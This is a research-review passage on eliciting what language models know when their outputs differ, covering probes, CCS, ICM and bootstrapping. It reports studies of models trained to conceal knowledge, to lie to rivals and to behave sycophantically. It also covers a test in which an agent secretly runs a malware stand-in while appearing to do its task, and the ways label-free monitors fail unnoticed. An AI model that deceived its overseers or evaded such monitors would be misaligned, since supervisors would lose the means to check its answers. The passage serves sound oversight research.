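A more direct test requires a model that can answer correctly but gives a mistaken person's answers. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) provides 96 such models, made by fine-tuning eight pretrained models on each of 12 datasets. They answer truthfully for Alice and make systematic errors for Bob. In arithmetic, for example, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, and in geography he thinks a region's largest city is its capital.

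The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts, where the model outputs the right answer, and tested them on Bob's, where its output can be wrong. In the middle layers, the probes usually gave the right answer instead of Bob's. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in AUROC between truthful and untruthful prompts. It still recovered 75% when the probes were trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest. In later layers, some probes reproduced Bob's mistakes. A model can therefore represent the right answer in a form that a probe can detect while it outputs someone else's error, but a supervisor has to probe the right layer.

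The label-free methods were less accurate than the best probes, which used correct labels. CCS and the principal component each recovered 54% of the gap on Bob's hard questions when trained on Alice's easy ones, but only 15% and 36% respectively when trained on all the questions, including Bob's. Even for these methods, the researchers used correct labels to decide which side of each probe meant true. The methods rarely switched to Bob's answers when the prompt changed. Mallen and colleagues concluded that this was their main advantage, and that doing without labels brought no direct benefit.

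Two other results make it harder to list the truth-like features and choose among them:

- Probes trained on Bob's answers did not simply follow the model's output when the researchers moved them to Alice's prompts. Mallen and colleagues see this as further evidence that the model's knowledge is separate from its output. But it may also mean that the model still represents Bob's answer while it answers as Alice, which would make his opinion as stable a feature as the truth.
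- Probes with random weights fairly often tracked either the truth or the model's output. A search for candidates could therefore return many overlapping directions instead of a few distinct ones.

Probes can also help a supervisor detect simulation without identifying the right answer. Mallen and colleagues recorded the outputs of probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual the outputs were on new questions. This measure distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95, although the detector had seen no untruthful answers. To use this method, a supervisor would need questions that the model was known to answer truthfully.

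Bob is much simpler than a real supervisor. He makes one kind of mistake per dataset, and his name in the prompt shows when to expect it. The models also learned his mistakes through fine-tuning, after they had learned about the world in pretraining. A strong model would learn about human beliefs and the facts together during pretraining, and it could represent the beliefs in as much detail as the facts. Farquhar and colleagues found that label-free methods often picked out a character's opinion when the prompt stated it.

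More recent research has tried to draw out knowledge that models conceal. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they knew it. One model gave replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective way to draw out the information was to write the first words of the model's reply and let the model continue. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona within the model to reveal what it knows. This research adds to the evidence that a model's knowledge can differ from its answers, but it doesn't show that a label-free method would select the model's own view over its prediction of someone else's.

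### An experiment that could separate them

A decisive experiment would use questions with three sets of answers: what people say at first, what they say after careful questioning, and what is true. The same people could supply the first two sets. The third could come from events or measurements that nobody knew about when the model was trained. Researchers would run each label-free method without showing it any of these answers, then check which set its answers matched on the questions where the three differ. Overall accuracy would be a poor test, because the three sets would agree on most questions.

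The researchers would also need to vary how well the model can predict these particular people, for example by training it on their answers to other questions. If the method kept finding the truth as those predictions improved, simulators would be much less of a worry in models of that kind. If its verdicts moved towards people's considered opinions, the unsupervised properties would be selecting the best human view instead of the truth. The finding that larger students copy fewer mistakes can't settle this, because those students were more capable at the task but had no special training in predicting their supervisors.

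## What happens when another feature is more salient than the intended one

A label-free method might find features other than the truth or a prediction of the supervisor's answers. For example, a model may represent the slant of a political statement or the tone of an online comment more prominently than whether the statement is true. The good results for CCS, ICM and bootstrapping come mostly from datasets without such a competing feature, and tasks that people can't check will probably have one.

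### Poems about the sun

ICM did no better than guessing when Wen and colleagues defined the better poem in each pair as the one that mentioned the sun, without telling the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the poems, and the researchers kept only pairs in which exactly one poem contained the word "sun".

ICM's labels may have followed the model's own idea of a good poem. Such labels would match the sun rule about half the time, as random labels would, because a good poem is no more likely than a bad one to mention the sun. Someone who didn't know the rule might have found the ranking sensible.

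Adding one sentence about the sun to the prompt would probably have solved this problem. It is more worrying when the prompt names the intended concept and the method still finds a different one.

### Testing the methods under worse conditions

Canavan and colleagues created datasets to find out how often this happens. Each method could use unlabelled examples of a hard task, labelled examples of a much easier task, and a pretrained Llama 3.1 model with 8 or 70 billion parameters. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning.

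Three methods used prompts: a zero-shot prompt, worked examples with random labels, and bootstrapping. The label-free probes were CCS, the first principal component and, as a baseline, a random direction. Canavan and colleagues also tested *easy-to-hard generalization*, which relies on labels for questions that people can check. They fitted a probe to labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then applied it to the hard task. To see what was achievable, they used prompts and probes with correct labels for the hard task.

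The researchers used correct labels to decide which end of each label-free probe meant "true", and they chose the layer where CCS worked best on ordinary maths problems. A real supervisor would have neither advantage, so the results are, if anything, too favourable to the probes.

### A professor's opinion and a politician's slant

In the first experiment, the model saw a right and a wrong solution to a school maths problem and had to say which was better. The researchers then added a sentence saying that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than five points, and rewriting one solution in the past or future tense changed it by less than two.

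Since the professor is right half the time, a method that always agreed with the professor would be 50% accurate. Suppose that a method is 85% accurate without the professor, and that it now follows the professor on a share *s* of the questions and otherwise performs as before. Its accuracy falls by

$$s\times(0.85-0.50)$$

A loss of ten points then means that the method follows the professor's opinion on about 29% of the questions, so its answers are a mixture of truth and that opinion.

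Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion does the most damage because it is the most salient of the three features. They did not measure salience separately, so this explanation is close to circular. Their next test is more informative because they ask for each of two competing concepts in turn.

One experiment used LIAR, a dataset of political statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement has one label for accuracy and another for political leaning (left-wing or right-wing), and the two are uncorrelated. When the prompt asked about political leaning, every method's answers matched the political labels better than the accuracy labels. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers still matched the political labels better, including those of the probe fitted to correct labels for number comparisons.

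The result was similar for comments from news sites. When the question was whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapping gave answers that matched the toxicity labels at least as well as the explicitness labels. Farquhar and colleagues had already shown that random words and a character's opinions could mislead label-free methods, but they had added those features themselves, whereas slant and toxicity were already in the data.

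The LIAR result may partly reflect gaps in the model's knowledge. An 8-billion-parameter model can probably recognize a left-wing statement more easily than it can check a claim about a state budget. If the model did not know whether a claim was true, no method could have elicited the answer. The cause would then be missing knowledge rather than a poor choice among the features the model had, but the supervisor would still receive labels that track politics instead of truth.

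### When nearly all the examples are safe

A supervisor looking for malicious code will usually have thousands of safe programs and few or no malicious ones. This should be a problem for CCS, because its normalization step removes more of the difference between true and false texts when the data are unbalanced. If "Yes" is right for a share *q* of the questions, the variance of truth that remains is

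$$4q(1-q)$$

This falls from 1 for balanced data to about 0.04 when 99% of the answers are the same, and to 0 when all of them are.

The results on maths problems only partly confirmed this prediction. When every solution in the training set was correct, CCS and the principal component did much worse than with balanced data, as expected. When every solution was wrong, they did at least as well as with balanced data, although the formula gives the same prediction for both cases. Canavan and colleagues call this surprising. One possible explanation is that the model represents some wrong solutions as more plausible than others, which would leave some variation for a probe to find.

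A more realistic test used sequences of ten commands that an AI agent had run. In the malicious sequences, the agent downloaded and ran a harmless stand-in for malware while appearing to do an assigned task. The methods had to rank safe sequences above malicious ones after training on data that was 50%, 99% or 100% safe. The table gives the reported AUROCs.

| Method and training data | 8-billion-parameter model | 70-billion-parameter model |
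|---|---|---|
| CCS, 50% safe | 0.75 | – |
| Number-comparison probe, no command data | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Every other method, 99% or 100% safe | At most 0.75 | At most 0.75 |

The number-comparison probe trains on statements about numbers, not on the commands, so the commands' balance can't affect it. Surprisingly, it was by a wide margin the best at finding malware with the larger model. But the test was flawed. A weaker model had written at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so a probe might have detected the weaker model's style instead of malice.

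The label-free methods did poorly on the commands even with balanced data, so imbalance was not the only difficulty. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) attribute this to other salient features, such as length, in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the same work. Safe and malicious sequences are about equally long, so a probe that sorted them by length would perform close to chance.

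A few confirmed malicious examples might make imbalance much less harmful. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compared probes trained on balanced data with probes trained on the same few positive examples and many more negative ones. With one to ten positive examples, the unbalanced probes had a higher AUROC, by 0.045 on spam emails and 0.055 on the MASK dataset. But these probes were trained on correct labels, and a supervisor who has never caught a malicious program has no positive examples to train them on.

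### Questions without a right answer

When Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with statements of political values, label-free methods were about as confident about the politics as about the maths. This test used the 70-billion-parameter model and statements such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental. The measure of relative confidence is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from variation among the maths scores:

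$$\frac{\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(G)+\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(P)+\tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2}$$

*G* stands for the maths scores, *P* for the political scores, and μ for the average of each. The table shows three invented patterns of scores.

| Maths solutions | Political statements | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right ones at +1, wrong ones at −1 | All at 0 | 100% |
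| Right ones at +1, wrong ones at −1 | Liberal ones at +1, conservative ones at −1 | 50% |
| Right ones at +1.2, wrong ones at +0.8 | Liberal ones at −0.8, conservative ones at −1.2 | 2% |

Like the label-free methods, the easy-to-hard ones stayed below 60%, although some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. CCS mainly separated maths from politics (last row), partly as a result of mixing two such different kinds of text. Bootstrapping came to label all the liberal statements correct (middle row). That failure is more dangerous in practice, because the supervisor receives confident political opinions in the same form as correct maths.

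### Combining probes and adding easy labels

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to combine many probes, in the hope that at least some track the truth. They used 128 or 256 directions as probes, either random directions or the leading principal components, and summed their scores. In the version without labels, each new probe gets a weight of +1 if it agrees with the running total on more than half the examples, and −1 otherwise. This stops the probes from cancelling out, but it also strengthens any feature most of them share. If many directions respond slightly to political leaning, their sum will respond to it strongly.

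The other remedy was to add easy labels to a label-free method. One version trained a probe on the CCS loss for the hard examples and an ordinary loss for the labelled number comparisons. Another combined the two remedies by weighting each probe according to how well it ranked the number comparisons:

$$\text{weight}\propto e^{(\text{AUROC}-0.5)/0.1}$$

A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 on the easy statements gets about 55 times the weight of one with 0.55.

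Two remedies helped on some datasets, but neither was reliable. On LIAR, only combinations of principal components gave answers that matched the facts better than they matched political leaning. These combinations did not avoid the toxicity feature in the news comments. Rescaling the probes to equal variance lowered accuracy when a professor gave an opinion.

A simple example shows why easy labels may not be enough. Let *T* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *P* be +1 for a left-wing statement, −1 for a right-wing one and 0 for a statement about numbers. Suppose that a probe's score is

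$$T+3P$$

On number comparisons the score is *T*, so the probe is always right and gets the highest weight. On political statements the possible scores are 4, 2, −2 and −4, and the politics always determines the sign. Politics never varies in the easy examples, so the easy labels can't eliminate this probe, though they would have eliminated one that responded only to politics, because it couldn't rank number comparisons.

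Canavan and colleagues did not test any method that fine-tunes the model, or any weak-to-strong training method such as the confidence loss. They also left out richer consistency checks, which might do better against some rival features. For example, joining a left-wing claim and a right-wing claim with "and" produces a statement that has no obvious slant but is still true or false. They also did not test a model that deliberately interferes with the method.

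### How far labels for easy questions carry over

The number-comparison probe's success with the larger model fits earlier evidence that a probe can learn something general from simple statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examined probes that Marks and Tegmark had fitted to statements about which number is larger or smaller. These probes were 97% accurate on statements about Spanish–English translations, while a classifier given only the wording of the statements was 49% accurate. The probes must therefore have used something in the activations that number comparisons and translations share.

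Results for fine-tuning are more mixed. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes several studies that contradict each other. In a 2024 study, models trained on easy questions did almost as well on hard questions as models trained on hard ones. In a 2025 study, training on the hardest questions worked best. The studies disagree partly because they measured difficulty in different ways, often by human judgement.

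Kordi and colleagues instead estimated difficulty from the results of thousands of language models, using a formula from educational testing. If a model has ability θ and a question has difficulty β, the probability of a right answer is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty answers correctly half the time, and one whose ability is 1 higher answers correctly 73% of the time. The researchers sorted each of six datasets into ten groups by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Training helped most on groups close in difficulty to the training group. When the gap in difficulty was large, training sometimes made the model less accurate.

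In the same experiments, people's measures of difficulty were also a poor guide to what is hard for models. The strongest correlation was 0.56, for answer length in one mathematics dataset, but answer length had a correlation of −0.28 on a broad exam. So a supervisor who picks questions that people find easy may be giving the model a mixture of questions that are easy and hard for it. However, these experiments trained models to solve problems, which is more demanding than selecting a concept that the model already has.

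The form of a task may affect generalization more than its difficulty does. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), nearly every method of training on easy problems improved results on hard problems of the same form. When the test presented the same procedures in a different form, training gave almost no benefit and sometimes made results worse.

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what models learn when easy examples fit both "true" and "sounds true". Their prompts contained correctly labeled obvious claims, such as "the Renaissance did not begin in Japan". The test claims were surprising truths, such as "a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year", or common misconceptions. A model that had learned "sounds true" from the examples would get these wrong.

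The concept the model picked up depended on which pretraining checkpoint the researchers tested. Accuracy rose and fell sharply between neighbouring checkpoints of the same model, even after trillions of words of training, while its results on ordinary benchmarks stayed steady. In a related test, the answers to the example sums were 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model had to do the next sum instead of continuing the count. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 81% at one checkpoint, 0% at the next and 82% at the one after. Larger models avoided the superficial pattern more often, but not reliably.

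This result counts against the idea that a concept simply is or isn't salient in a model. A little more pretraining changed which concept prevailed, even though the labels, the prompt and the model's general ability were all nearly the same.

### Two probes that pass the same test

Checking a probe on more easy questions can miss such failures, and *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows why. In its experiments, the prompt gives a model a secret value of 0 or 1. The model should report the value truthfully to an ally and report the opposite to a rival. On the ally's prompts, the true value and the answer the model should give are always the same, so a probe fitted to those prompts could represent either.

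One of the models, with 9 billion parameters, had learned through rewards to lie to rivals every time. A probe fitted to the ally's prompts had an AUROC of 0.006 on the rival's prompts, so it ranked nearly every pair backwards. The model still represented the true value, however, since a probe fitted to both kinds of prompt scored 1.000.

In another model, Jayabahu compared two probes that were both 100% accurate on new prompts from the ally. He fitted one to the exact wording used in the test and the other to slightly different wording. On the rival's prompts, they scored 0.080 and 0.986, and nothing in the ally's prompts could have shown which probe to trust.

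The remedy was to include examples where the two concepts disagree. The second kind of probe in the first experiment also had about twice as many training examples, which may explain some of its advantage. And the task was unusually simple because the prompt states the secret value, so the probe may only be reading a copy of it.

### Describing the supervisor to the model

Sometimes the supervisor knows what the rival feature is. For example, people who rate chatbots tend to reward agreement, and models learn *sycophancy*, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) proposed telling the model during training how flawed its evaluator is, then telling it after training that the evaluator is strict.

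One experiment used sums of one-digit numbers. The model had to say whether a user's answer was right. It earned a reward of *s* for accepting a wrong answer and 1 for rejecting one, where *s* ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. Each prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. After training, the prompt described an evaluator who could not be swayed at all, a description the model had never seen. The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. Training with random descriptions made no difference. In three of the nine training runs, however, the method failed and the model stayed sycophantic.

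The rewards also contained more information about the truth than a weak supervisor may have. Whenever *s* was below 1, the model earned most by judging the sum correctly, so part of the training rewarded the intended behaviour. In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted articles, each labelled with its slant, and then asked it to write unbiased ones. An automated judge rated 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% when the training articles had no labels. The same model scored 82.0% without this training, so the labels prevented less than half of the drop.

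### Failures that nobody notices

The researchers could detect all of these failures because they had correct labels. Canavan and colleagues warn that on a real task, an unsuitable method could fail without anyone noticing. Even a method that works at first can be hard to use. When Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tried to reproduce ICM in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, the accuracy of its labels rose and then collapsed. They considered it unfair to report the peak accuracy, because a supervisor without correct labels would not have known when to stop.

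The method's own scores are poor substitutes for labels. In the national surveys that Mahbub and colleagues studied, correcting a few labels raised accuracy but lowered coherence. Confidence is also a poor substitute. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that probes trained to predict a model's uncertainty could not separate its right answers from its wrong ones. This was especially clear on questions about common misconceptions, which models often get wrong with confidence.

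Some other checks need no correct labels. In the maths experiment, for example, a supervisor could change which solution the professor supports and count how many of the method's verdicts change. The right answer stays the same, so whenever a verdict changes, either the old or the new one is wrong. The method that follows the professor on 29% of the questions would change its verdict on all of them. But this works only for features that someone can edit separately, and reversing the slant of a political statement usually changes what it claims.

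The supervisor could check for a feature like slant by using the method to label the same statements for both slant and accuracy. If slant and accuracy are unrelated and each label is equally common, the two sets of labels should match about half the time. If the method sorts the statements in nearly the same way both times, the two sets can't both be correct. To run this check, the supervisor would have to think of the rival concept first and know roughly how it relates to the truth.

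Canavan and colleagues recommend testing methods on datasets with known answers and the same difficulties as the real task. A reader of the post by Shrivastava and colleagues worried that developers would then add just enough training data to pass each new benchmark. Someone replied that a method that solved 90% of the problem could still be valuable if it also did so on tests other people had built. Canavan and colleagues accept that a method could pass all of their tests and still fail on a real task for reasons nobody had foreseen.

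The most direct evidence would come from investigating some of the verdicts thoroughly, however much work that takes. It takes a lot when problems are rare. If 1% of programs are malicious, a supervisor must pick 299 at random to have a 95% chance of including at least one. Investigating only the programs that the method ranks as most suspicious would take less work, but it would miss any kind of malice that the method fails to detect. If people can't recognize a malicious program even after studying it closely, neither approach will supply the missing labels.
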